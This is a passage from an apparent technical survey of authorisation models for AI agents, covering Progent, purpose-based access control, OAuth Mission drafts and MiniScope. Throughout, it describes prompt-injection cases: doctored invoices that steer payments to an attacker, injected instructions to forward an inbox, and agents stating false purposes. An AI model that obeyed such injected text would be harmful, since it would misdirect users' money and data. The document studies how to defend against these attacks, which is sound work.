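Progent controls the tool call directly. In the framework that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, a policy is a list of rules, each of which has the form:

allow | forbid *tool* when {conditions on the arguments}, fallback *f*

The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, check the length of a list or match a text pattern. After a refusal, Progent's fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. Progent checks "forbid" rules first. It allows a call to tool t with arguments v exactly when no "forbid" rule for t is true of v and at least one "allow" rule for t is. The check does not use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

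According to Zhou and Zhang, AC4A requires an accurate model of the application, while Progent requires knowledge of what each tool's arguments mean and who may change the policy. Progent's rules also apply to individual tools, so if two tools can send email, each needs its own rule to restrict the recipient. AC4A can instead attach one permission to the resource both tools use.

Writing exact rules for every task by hand would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. For each proposed change, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. If so, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. In Shi and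 colleagues' example, the agent looks up the user's name on the messaging service Slack and finds that it is "alice", so Progent narrows the policy to let the agent message only alice. The agent then encounters an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the model follows the instruction and proposes to allow email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

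This guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the initial policy lets the accounts agent pay any account, and the model then narrows the policy to an account number it read in a doctored invoice. The solver would accept the change because the new policy allows fewer calls, and the agent could then pay only the attacker's account.

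Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to injected text meant to divert them, and on ASB, which covers ten other scenarios. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also generated the policies. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

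One comparison in the AgentDojo test is relevant to the choice between restricting operation types and restricting arguments. A rival defence asked a model which tools the task required and removed the rest. More attacks succeeded against it than against Progent, and agents completed fewer of their real tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring arguments, which meant it could only allow or block a tool entirely. If a task requires sending one email, for example, the email tool must stay available, and an attacker could use it to send out the contents of the inbox.

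In the main experiments, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore could not block anything, and the low attack rates reflect how well the model wrote policies. A policy written from the user's request alone and never updated already reduced the AgentDojo attack rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the review need not take much of a user's time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later models are harder to fool. Attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time with no defence and 0.5 per cent with Progent.

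Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another. It also does not cover false statements in the agent's written answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assessed an earlier version, objected that injected text could lead the model to loosen the policy. The solver and the approval step now address that problem if someone reviews the expansions. The paper also warned that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

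AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". But the sample rule requires the amount to be below 500, so it would not let John use the tool for a refund of exactly $500.

### A payment rule and the five cases

For the invoice task, the finance manager could keep the CRUD matrix and add one rule in Progent's form:

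```
allow create_payment
when { supplier == "S-117" and
       account == "A-2093" and
       amount == 4800 and
       currency == "EUR" }
```

The supplier and account numbers must come from a verified record, such as the list of payout accounts in Mellafe Zuvic's design, not from the invoice. When these values are fixed in advance, the rule changes two of the five results.

| Case | CRUD matrix alone | Matrix and payment rule |
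|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | update fails, but a payment call with the attacker's account number passes | both fail |
| Double payment | both payments pass | both payments pass |
| Excess disclosure | email passes | email passes |
| Unrelated access | payroll request fails | payroll request fails |
| Corrected total of 4,830 euros | payment passes | payment fails |

The protection against paying the wrong payee works only if the payment tool takes the account number as an argument. Some tools take only the supplier's name and look up the account themselves. With these tools, if an attacker has already changed the supplier's record by another route, the agent's call is identical to the legitimate one and the payment goes to the attacker. The matrix still needs to deny the agent permission to update the record, and everyone else's ability to edit it needs to be controlled too.

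The policy allows the double payment because the repeated call has the same arguments as the original. AWS states that in AgentCore the only context available to a rule is the input of the current call. Such a rule cannot depend on whether an earlier payment went through. The matrix lets the agent read payments, so the agent could check before trying again, but the policy does not require this.

The payment rule does not apply to email. A similar rule for the email tool could require the recipient to be the named colleague and the only attachment to be the receipt, which would stop the agent from attaching the whole supplier file. The agent could still paste the file's contents into the message body, and it would be hard to write a text pattern that recognised every sensitive detail.

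The drawback of the more precise rule is that it refuses the payment of 4,830 euros for the corrected invoice, whereas the plain matrix allowed payments of any amount. The manager could allow anything from 4,800 to 4,850 euros, but the agent could then overpay by up to 50 euros without anyone noticing. She could instead have Progent ask her about each refused payment, but then she would have to find out why the total changed. She couldn't tell from the call, because its arguments would be the same whether a supplier had corrected a mistake or a fraudster had added 30 euros.

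## Purpose: authority by the reason for an action

A clerk may open the supplier file to pay an invoice or to compile a mailing list for the marketing department. The clerk's role and the operation, a read, are the same in both cases, but a privacy rule may allow the payment and forbid the mailing list, because such rules mostly restrict what an organisation may use data for. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, give the example of a company that promises to use customers' details only for billing and for resolving problems with its service. The company must still decide which employees may see the details, but a rule based only on roles and operation types would not cover their reasons for doing so.

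A purpose is the reason someone accesses data or takes an action. Purpose-based access control compares the purpose of a request with the purposes for which the organisation may use the data, and refuses the request if none match.

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that the database itself should make this comparison. The name refers to the Hippocratic oath, in which physicians promise to keep their patients' secrets. Under two of the paper's ten principles, a database stores the purposes for which the organisation collected each piece of personal information, and runs only queries consistent with those purposes. Other principles limit how much data the organisation collects, how long it keeps the data and who outside the organisation receives it.

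In one example, a customer of an online bookseller, Alice, lets it use her data only to complete her purchase, while another customer, Bob, also agrees to receive recommendations. Every query has a purpose tag, so a query tagged "recommendations" returns Bob's books but not Alice's. The database deletes Alice's order after a month and keeps Bob's for ten years.

Agrawal and colleagues also imagined a dishonest employee, Mallory, who works in customer service. When Mallory requests credit card details with the tag "purchase", the database refuses, because only the charging application may read them for that purpose. Mallory then uses the same tag to request the email address of every registered customer. Customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so the query passes both access checks. That leaves a detector, which compares each query with the department's usual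 ones. Those might cover only open orders and fewer than 1,000 records a day. The detector would flag Mallory's query, but it would probably miss a thief who took a few hundred addresses a day from open orders.

### Byun and Li's purpose tree

Agrawal and colleagues offered a sketch and a list of open problems. Byun and Li worked out an exact rule for deciding whether a purpose matches. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. An accounts department might use this one:

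```
any business purpose
├── accounts
│   ├── pay invoices
│   └── audit
└── marketing
    ├── email offers
    └── phone offers
```

Each piece of data carries a label with two sets of purposes, an allowed set A and a prohibited set P. Let A↓ be the purposes in A together with all their descendants in the tree. Let P↕ be the purposes in P together with all their descendants and all their ancestors. The permitted purposes are then

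permitted(A, P) = A↓ − P↕

and a request made for purpose q may use the data exactly when q is in this set.

Suppose a supplier lets the company use its contact details for accounts and for marketing, but not for email offers. The label has A = {accounts, marketing} and P = {email offers}, which gives:

- A↓ = {accounts, pay invoices, audit, marketing, email offers, phone offers}
- P↕ = {email offers, marketing, any business purpose}
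- permitted = {accounts, pay invoices, audit, phone offers}

The company may still telephone the supplier with offers, because "phone offers" is neither above nor below "email offers" in the tree. It may not use the details for "marketing", although the supplier allowed that, because someone who obtained them for marketing in general could use them to send email. (Readers who check a similar example in Byun and Li's manuscript will find telephone marketing missing from the printed answer, but the definition retains it.)

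Removing the ancestors means that nobody can obtain more data by stating a vaguer purpose, because whenever the rule permits a general purpose, it also permits every purpose below it. A query that states no purpose counts as a request for the most general one, so it can use only data that the company has allowed for every purpose and prohibited for none. This is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but the system applies no purpose check to tables that nobody has labelled.

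In other designs, users can avoid restrictions by stating a broader purpose. *PuRBAC*, by Masoumzadeh and Joshi, attaches permissions to purposes and purposes to roles, and lets administrators add conditions. In their example, a sales employee who needs to tell a customer about a problem with an order may look up the customer's telephone number only with the customer's consent and between 10 am and 4 pm. If she gives the broader purpose "inform customer", the time limit no longer applies. *PuRBAC* therefore lets an administrator stop staff from stating the broader purpose, while still applying that purpose's conditions to the narrower one.

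### Filtering the results of a query

A company can attach Byun and Li's labels to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. Labels on cells allow the most precise control, because they can record that one customer agrees to marketing calls and another refuses them. To enforce the labels, the system rewrites each query before running it. If an employee asks for customers' names and telephone numbers "for marketing", the system adds a condition that the labels on both cells permit marketing. A customer who allows marketing use of their name but not their number is left out of the results. Byun and Li note that the system could instead return the name and leave the number blank.

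The system must also check data that a query uses without displaying it. Suppose an outside marketing firm may see customers' names but not their incomes, and someone acting for the firm requests the names of customers who earn more than 100,000. The results would contain only names, but they would reveal that each person listed earns more than that amount. Byun and Li's system checks the labels on every column that the query uses to select rows, so it would leave out any customer whose income label prohibits use for outside marketing.

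The check takes little computation because the system stores each set of purposes as a string of bits, one bit per purpose, and needs only two operations to compare a request with a label. Byun and Li timed the checks on an Oracle database filled with synthetic data. Queries ran more slowly with labels on cells than with labels on rows, and slowed further with each additional column they read. They were hardly slower with a tree of 14 purposes than with a tree of five. By Byun and Li's storage formula, labelling every cell in a table with seven columns and 14 purposes adds about 25 bytes to each row. This doubled the size of the table with the shortest rows, but is a small increase when rows are long. On tables with a million rows, the checks slowed queries noticeably until Byun and Li built indexes that stored the results in advance.

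These measurements cover only the time and space the checks take. Byun and Li had not yet programmed the automatic rewriting, so they edited the test queries by hand. They also set every label to permit every purpose.

### How the system learns the purpose

The calculation is reliable only if the system has the correct purpose for the request. Byun and Li considered three ways to determine it. Users can state their purpose with each request, which is simple but requires complete trust in them. A company can register a purpose for each application, which works for a program that does one job but not for one that accesses data for several purposes. The system can also infer the purpose from the circumstances. When someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular application during business hours, they are probably shipping something. Byun and Li thought it might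 be difficult to make such inferences accurately and efficiently.

In this model, users state their purpose, and a check based on roles determines whether they may state it. For example, an administrator might allow only members of the email marketing team whose duties include service updates to state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. The check establishes that a person is entitled to give a reason, but not that the reason is true. Mallory, who works in customer service and is entitled to say "purchase", would pass the check even if that were not the real reason.

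A current lawsuit concerns much the same problem. In January 2026 Epic, which makes health record software, and four healthcare organisations sued the data network Health Gorilla and several other companies. They allege that Health Gorilla enabled companies to obtain nearly 300,000 patient records by setting up fictitious healthcare providers, and that the data was used for purposes such as finding potential clients for lawyers (MedCity News, 2026). *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (healthapiguy) says the complaint accuses these companies of falsely giving "Treatment" as the purpose of their requests. Health Gorilla denies the allegations. In February, *Health Gorilla Asks Court to Dismiss Epic Lawsuit* (Wicklund, 2026) reported that it had filed a motion to dismiss the case.

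Whatever the court decides, the case shows how much such a system depends on whoever verifies the stated purpose. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* explains that the national frameworks for exchanging records leave it to the companies that operate the networks, including Health Gorilla, to vet requests.

An agent's stated purpose is even less reliable than an employee's, because a language model generates it and an injected instruction can determine what it is. Suppose the accounts agent inherits the finance manager's roles, including payroll officer. If the agent follows an instruction in a doctored invoice to open the payroll file and give "pay salaries" as the reason, the role check succeeds, because the manager is entitled to give that reason.

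Registering a purpose in advance is safer because the software that starts the accounts agent can attach "pay invoices" to every call, where the language model cannot change it. This works for an agent that only pays invoices, but a general assistant might pay an invoice and then plan a party, so its purpose has to come from each new request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate blocks any tool the agent could otherwise use if the request does not justify the tool's effect. Task-bound grants, which end with the task, apply a similar idea to permissions. According to the paper, the certificate supports a decision about one action but does not prove that every later use of the data will fit the purpose.

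### A definition based on planning

So far a purpose has been only a name, and people can disagree about what it covers. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, give the example of a company that collects email addresses for "communication". The company can claim that this covers both bills and advertisements, although most of its users would accept only the bills.

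In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) objected that earlier systems all assumed someone had already decided which actions were for which purpose. They proposed defining an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible.

The main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice, which offers a new way of testing X-rays for bone damage. He X-rays a patient and sends the patient's record to his practice. US health privacy law lets him do this for treatment but not merely to earn a fee. He says it was for treatment, and an auditor has to decide whether to believe him.

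Tschantz and colleagues model the physician's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard tool for planning when actions have uncertain results. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as "the X-ray is clear" or "the X-ray is unclear"
- a set of actions, such as taking an X-ray, sending the record or making a diagnosis
- the probability t(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
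- a reward r(s, a), which measures how far action a in state s satisfies the purpose
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one

A strategy σ selects an action σ(s) for every state. Its value in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what it can expect to follow:

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ t(s′ | s, σ(s)) V(σ, s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best strategy has the highest value in every state. Each purpose has its own reward function, so the best strategy for treating patients may differ from the best strategy for earning fees.

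In the physician's case, a diagnosis earns a treatment reward of 12 and every other action earns nothing. With probability 0.9, the X-ray is clear enough for him to make the diagnosis himself. Otherwise he needs his practice's test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. Tschantz and colleagues don't give a discount factor, so this example assumes γ = 0.9.

If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis and reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and doing nothing is worth 0. Someone planning only for treatment would therefore send the record only when the X-ray is unclear. If the hospital's log shows that the physician sent the record despite a clear X-ray, the auditor can conclude that he broke the rule.

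The discount penalises a pointless step before the diagnosis but not one after it. After the diagnosis, the physician could send the record to his practice without reducing the treatment reward, so under the plain model that step could be part of a best plan. To exclude it, Tschantz and colleagues add the option of stopping. If two strategies are equally good but one keeps acting where the other stops, they discard the longer one. They call this requirement non-redundancy.

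Non-redundancy is a weaker requirement than necessity, which would rule out too many actions. A physician who could reach a diagnosis through either a specialist's test or an MRI scan needs neither one in particular, but whichever he chooses is for diagnosis. An action also does not have to succeed to be for a purpose. Sending the record is still for treatment when the practice's test fails, as it does one time in five.

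### The survey

Some earlier systems in effect counted an action as being for a purpose only if it advanced that purpose. To find out which definition was closer to ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read four short stories about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's medical record with an outside specialist, which hospital policy allows only for treating the patient. The worker's plan aims solely to treat the patient in two stories and solely to reduce costs in the other two. The specialist succeeds in one story of each pair and fails in the other.

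Tschantz and colleagues excluded 20 of the 207 people who completed the survey for making two or more mistakes on simple questions about the stories. The remaining 187 answered as follows when asked whether the case worker had obeyed the policy. A few chose "I don't know".

| Goal of the plan | Treatment succeeded? | Obeyed | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | yes | 182 | 3 |
| Treat the patient | no | 177 | 8 |
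| Reduce costs | yes | 45 | 133 |
| Reduce costs | no | 31 | 147 |

Most people judged the case worker by what the worker intended. When the worker had meant to treat the patient, 95 per cent said he or she had obeyed the policy, even though the treatment failed. The outcome had a small effect. In the stories about cutting costs, 45 people approved when the patient happened to recover and 31 when the patient did not, a statistically significant difference.

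The survey supports the planning definition for cases where everyone knows the plan. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a plan in each story may have led people to think in terms of plans. The stories also stated the worker's goal as a fact, which an auditor cannot know for certain.

### What an auditor can infer from behaviour

An auditor sees only what someone did, and the same behaviour can fit several plans. For example, when an X-ray is unclear, a physician sends the record to his practice whether he cares only about the patient or only about the fee. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule that allows data to be used for only one purpose.

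They reply that an auditor can still rule purposes out. The auditor works out everything a person planning only for treatment might have done and compares it with the log. If nothing matches, the person broke the rule that allows only treatment. If the rule instead forbids acting for profit, the person obeyed it if the log matches nothing a profit-seeker would have done. An auditor with little time can concentrate on behaviour that fits profit but not treatment. At worst, the physician whose referral fits both made a referral suited to treatment but made it for profit.

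*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a follow-up by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, distinguishes two standards of compliance. The "cognitive" standard requires a person to have planned without the forbidden information. The "behaviorist" standard requires only that the person acted as someone planning without it might have.

The follow-up's example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It can show an advertisement worth 9 when shown to women and 3 when shown to men, one with those values reversed, or one worth 7 for everybody. If the network ignores gender and expects equal numbers of women and men, the first two are each worth 6 on average, so it should always show the third. A network fails the audit if it shows the first advertisement whenever a woman visits, but passes if it always shows the third, even if its only reason is a kickback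 from the advertiser.

The behaviorist standard also has a loophole. If the neutral advertisement comes in two equally good versions, the network can show one version to women and the other to men. Each choice is among the best available, so each passes the audit, but the network has still used the visitor's gender. An auditor could catch this by comparing how the network treats many visitors.

A failed audit isn't conclusive proof of bad faith either. Tschantz and colleagues list four possible explanations: the person pursued another purpose, used forbidden information, understood the situation differently, or planned badly. They concede that their model sets an unrealistically high standard for people's planning. Similarly, an agent that opens three irrelevant documents before it finds the right invoice may merely be inefficient, but its log would look much like that of an agent that had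 been snooping.

The method also requires a model of everything the person could have done. In tests where physicians chose between reading patients' records and studying general medical literature, a single audit took up to 27 seconds when the model had 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes when it had 16,250. Computers have become faster since 2012, but an agent also has far more possible actions than the physicians had. A check before every tool call would need a much simpler model.

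Simulations can, however, help an organisation write simpler rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues calculated when a physician could justify reading the record of someone who was not yet a patient. If the physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing that person, reading the record had to improve that person's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would improve treatment generally. A hospital could reasonably turn that result into a rule against reading such records unless the physician has a specific reason to expect the patient.

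De Masellis and colleagues define each purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order, and a monitor checks each step before it happens. For example, when the purpose is to find a student a job, an employee must interview the student before looking at any records, and may see exam results only if the student agrees. The monitor must also determine whether the available staff can still complete the workflow. This calculation is computationally hard even with a single separation-of-duty rule, and the monitor must repeat it at every request. A workflow would suit routine invoices, but it takes away much of the agent's freedom to choose its own steps.

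### The five cases by purpose

Suppose the company labels the supplier file and the payments account with the purpose "pay invoices", and the payroll file with "pay salaries". The accounting software attaches "pay invoices" to every call the agent makes, and the agent cannot change that purpose. Afterwards, an auditor compares the agent's log with the best plan for paying this invoice and sending the receipt.

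| Case | Purpose labels, checked before each call | Audit against the best plan, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | update and payment both pass | flagged if the model assumes the agent knew the right account |
| Double payment | both payments pass | flagged if the agent could have checked first |
| Excess disclosure | email passes | passes unless the model gives disclosure a cost |
| Unrelated access | payroll request fails | flagged |
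| Corrected total of 4,830 euros | payment passes | passes |

Labels work best against unrelated access. They block the payroll request even if the agent's role allows it to read every company record, so the company does not need a new role for each kind of task. If the agent could state its own purpose, this protection would depend on the agent's honesty and on which purposes its role let it claim.

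In the wrong-payee case, the labels allow the agent to change the supplier's bank details because they restrict the purposes for which it may use the data, not the operations it may perform, so the company must still deny it permission to update the file. The planning definition has more trouble here, because the agent may be trying to pay the supplier. If it believes the instruction in the invoice, it acts for the permitted purpose, because changing the bank details is part of its plan to settle the bill. The same was true of the case worker when the treatment failed. An auditor who knows the correct account will see that the payment went to the wrong one, but the error was in what the agent believed.

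The label check allows the email with the supplier file attached because the agent had a valid reason to read the file, and Byun and Li's model does not track data after a permitted read. The audit may also miss the extra attachment, because sending one email with two attachments is a single action and delivers the receipt just as well as an email with one. Tschantz and colleagues note that a purpose restriction does not require anyone to use as little information as possible.

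The corrected invoice goes through, but labels, like roles, put no limit on the amount.

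## Fitting an agent's permissions to its task

The purpose label "pay invoices" covers every invoice the company will ever receive, but the finance manager has asked the agent to pay only one. Authorisation models for agents therefore tend to use a narrower form of purpose, the task-bound grant, which is authority that a principal gives an agent for one approved task and that ends with the task. Unlike a purpose label, which gives a reason, the grant lists what the agent may do.

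*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) has a formal definition. For a task t, let tools(t) be the tools it needs, and let ops(t, s) be the operations it needs on tool s. The grant is

Π(t) = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t) and x ∈ ops(t, s)}

The agent receives Π(t) when the task starts and loses it when the task ends. For the invoice, Π(t) would let the agent search documents, read a supplier record, create a payment and send an email. The difficult part is working out what a task needs, which the definition leaves out by taking the functions "tools" and "ops" as given.

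A user's request does not specify the permissions an agent needs. Surapani and colleagues point out that someone who tells an agent to summarise a report and send it has stated a goal, and a system cannot check a tool call against a goal. The system needs explicit limits on operations, objects, recipients and time, and OAuth scopes leave out most of these.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, describe what this is like for a user. On Monday Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. It checks her calendar and the weather, looks at parks, and on Tuesday afternoon asks for permission to book one. Her screen shows only the scopes "parks.book" and "calendar.write". She cannot ask which park it chose or what it costs, and she could easily mistake the request for phishing. If she later cancels the picnic, OAuth has no standard command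 to withdraw everything she allowed for it, because its revocation standard deals with one token at a time. (A token is the credential an agent presents with each request.)

### The Mission draft for OAuth

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, should keep a record of the approved task and tie every token to it. The record is called a Mission.

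The agent's software first sends a description of the task directly to the server rather than through the user's browser. The description must contain a goal in plain words, the addresses of the services the task needs and an expiry time. It may also contain constraints in plain words and a list of specific permissions the software proposes. The server treats the description as an untrusted proposal.

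The server then works out the permissions. Each entry names a resource, the permitted actions and any constraints. For the accounts agent, the result might be:

| Resource | Action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice archive | search | none |
| Record of supplier S-117 | read | none |
| Payments | create | at most 4,800 euros |
| Email | send | only to addresses at the company |

McGuinness defines standard constraints for amounts and recipients' domains, but none for payees. A company that wanted to limit payments to a specific account number would have to define its own constraint and make sure the payment service could interpret it.

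Next, the finance manager approves the permissions. The server must show her the derived list, not just the goal, because the two might not match. If the list changes before she agrees, the server must ask again. Once she has approved, the server computes one hash of the task description and another of the permissions. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and it changes if the text is altered, so an auditor can tell whether anyone has edited the record since.

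Every token issued for the Mission contains the Mission's identifier, the hash of the full list of approved permissions, and some or all of those permissions. The server can issue a narrower token than the manager approved, such as one that works only with the email service, but never a broader one. An entry counts as narrower if its resource and actions fall within an approved entry and it keeps or tightens each of that entry's constraints. The server could therefore issue a token for payments of up to 1,000 euros, but not one for payments with no limit. The service that receives the token enforces the entries itself, and must refuse the request if it does not understand a constraint. However, an older service that reads only scopes would ignore the limit of 4,800 euros.

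A Mission is active until someone revokes it or it expires. After that, the server stops issuing and renewing tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, which takes five minutes in McGuinness's example, unless the service checks the Mission's current state with the server.

The basic design has no state for a finished task. The description can include signs of success, but only for people to read. If the agent pays the invoice on Tuesday and the Mission expires on Friday, it can still obtain tokens for payments until Friday unless someone revokes the Mission. A separate, optional specification adds a way to mark a Mission as complete. A company that wants the grant to end with the task will need that specification or an expiry time measured in minutes.

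The description may also state a purpose, but the server must not use the purpose to grant, widen or restrict authority, so an agent gains nothing by giving a false one. By contrast, the purpose labels in the previous section decided every request.

McGuinness's proposal is an individual draft, published in July 2026 as version 00 and due to expire on 7 January 2027. Such drafts are working documents that can be replaced at any time, so a company cannot assume that other firms' software will support it. An earlier proposal, *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), would also have added the task's context to tokens, but it was last revised in February 2026 and has since expired.

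### Deriving permissions from a task description

McGuinness leaves the second step, turning the description into permissions, to each server's policy, so two servers may derive different lists from the same description. The draft recommends that the server start from the permissions the software proposes and narrow them by fixed rules, because the same input then always gives the same result. It allows servers to generate permissions from free text but discourages it. Someone still has to decide whether a proposed permission belongs to the task, and several research groups have tried using a language model for this.

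El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, tested how well a model can match scopes to a task. In their design, a trusted program records the user's request before the agent receives it and sends a copy to the authorisation server. When the agent asks for scopes, the server compares them with the original request. A sentence hidden in an invoice, for example, can change which scopes the agent asks for, but it can't change the request the server checks them against.

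Researchers built a dataset called ASTRA because no suitable test data existed. They drew sets of one, two or three tools from 12 public MCP servers, which had between 10 and 90 tools each. For each set, they had GPT-4o write three realistic tasks that required the tools without asking for them directly. This produced 1,056 tasks for each set size. They then simulated agents that requested either the right tools or wrong ones. Four-fifths of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right one, and the rest came from a different server.

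One method had GPT-4o describe an ideal tool for the task and then measured how closely the real tools' descriptions resembled it. On single-tool tasks it almost never approved a wrong tool, but it refused 45 per cent of the right ones. The other method simply asked GPT-4o whether the requested tool suited the task. It worked far better on single tools, but did worse as tasks needed more of them:

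| Tools the task needs | Right requests approved | Approved requests that were right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Two | 82% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Three | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, and a perfect matcher would score 1. The decline comes mainly from refusing valid requests. These errors compound because an agent normally needs all of its tools. If the model approves each of three tools independently with probability 0.57, it approves all three with probability 0.57³, or about 0.19, and so wrongly restricts about 81 per cent of three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a similar rate, 78 per cent.

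The invoice task needs four tools, one more than the largest ASTRA task. The model also assesses each tool separately, so it may treat a preparatory step, such as searching an archive, as unrelated to making a payment. On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks often read like a list of steps, the model approved 86 per cent of correct requests even when a task needed three tools. A manager who spells out the steps would therefore probably get better results, though she would be doing some of the agent's planning.

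Current models would probably score higher than GPT-4o. But El Helou and colleagues chose the wrong tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose one that looked plausible. Even a perfect matcher of this kind would only determine which tools the agent may use. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), instead derives permission for a specific operation, which includes both the tool and the values in the call. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark and a separate deployment of the agent OpenClaw, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call.

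### MiniScope: permissions for a proposed plan

A plan is easier to work from than a description, because it lists the calls the agent intends to make. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent first submits its plan. A conventional program, with no language model, then calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. If the user has not already granted these scopes, MiniScope requests them. It then checks each call against what the user granted. The agent cannot bypass MiniScope, because MiniScope holds the user's passwords and tokens.

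MiniScope's calculation starts from the services' documentation, which lists the methods (individual operations) that each scope allows. If scope B allows every method that scope A allows, MiniScope places A below B. The names of scopes are an unreliable guide to this order. In Microsoft's Outlook, "Mail.Read" is not a narrower version of "Mail.ReadWrite", despite their names.

Taking the narrowest scope for each call does not always give the best total, because one scope can cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached by more than one route through the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x(v) be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and let c(v) be the cost of v, based on how many methods v allows. It minimises

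Σ c(v) x(v)

on condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan.

Adding up the costs in this way can make the program select broader permissions than necessary when scopes overlap. Suppose one scope allows 3 methods, another allows 8, and 2 methods are in both. Together they allow 9 methods but cost 11. If a broader scope allows those 9 methods and one more, it costs 10, so the program selects it. A different cost formula would fix this, and Zhu and colleagues designed the solver so that developers can supply their own.

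An evaluation compared the solver with language models on synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Each model received the plan and the list of scopes and had to choose the smallest sufficient set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same set as the solver for 70 to 83 per cent of requests, while two open models did so for 20 to 34 per cent. The models did worst when a plan involved several services. The solver accounted for only 1 to 6 per cent of the agent's running time.

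Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used to reach other services in 2025. Six requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading but requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, including deletion, when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope handles some injected instructions well. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks for permission to delete messages, and the user can see that something is wrong. MiniScope offers no protection when an attack stays within the granted scopes. For example, an agent with permission to create payments could pay the wrong account without triggering a new permission request.

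### Relevance and authority

The agent produces the plan, so the solver shows only what the agent would need to carry it out. ASTRA's matcher checks whether a tool suits the task, and an action can pass both tests even if nobody has authorised it.

In one task from *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, a user asks the agents to review pending vendor payments, check each against the purchase orders, and prepare a batch for approval before anyone initiates a payment. Paying the vendors is relevant to the task, since it is the reason for preparing the batch, but it is the one action the user has reserved. The benchmark therefore lists required and reserved actions separately for each task.

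Task Shield, a defence against prompt injection, checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang classify this as a test of relevance that does not itself grant authority. It can still catch an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger when the task is to pay an invoice. On its own, though, it might well allow the vendor payments.

Conseca, another system in their survey, derives a policy from context that the designer has marked as trusted. A doctored invoice has no influence on the policy because it is not marked as trusted. Trusting a source's facts is different from letting it approve actions. A company directory can establish the address of the colleague who should get the receipt, but it cannot approve sending her the supplier file as well. Zhou and Zhang argue that a system must record each source's role as well as where the information came from.

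The safest arrangement keeps the model out of decisions about its own permissions. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), human reviewers specify the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model cannot write or extend these permissions. This works for known tasks, such as paying invoices, but an assistant that receives a new kind of request every hour would need a reviewer constantly available.

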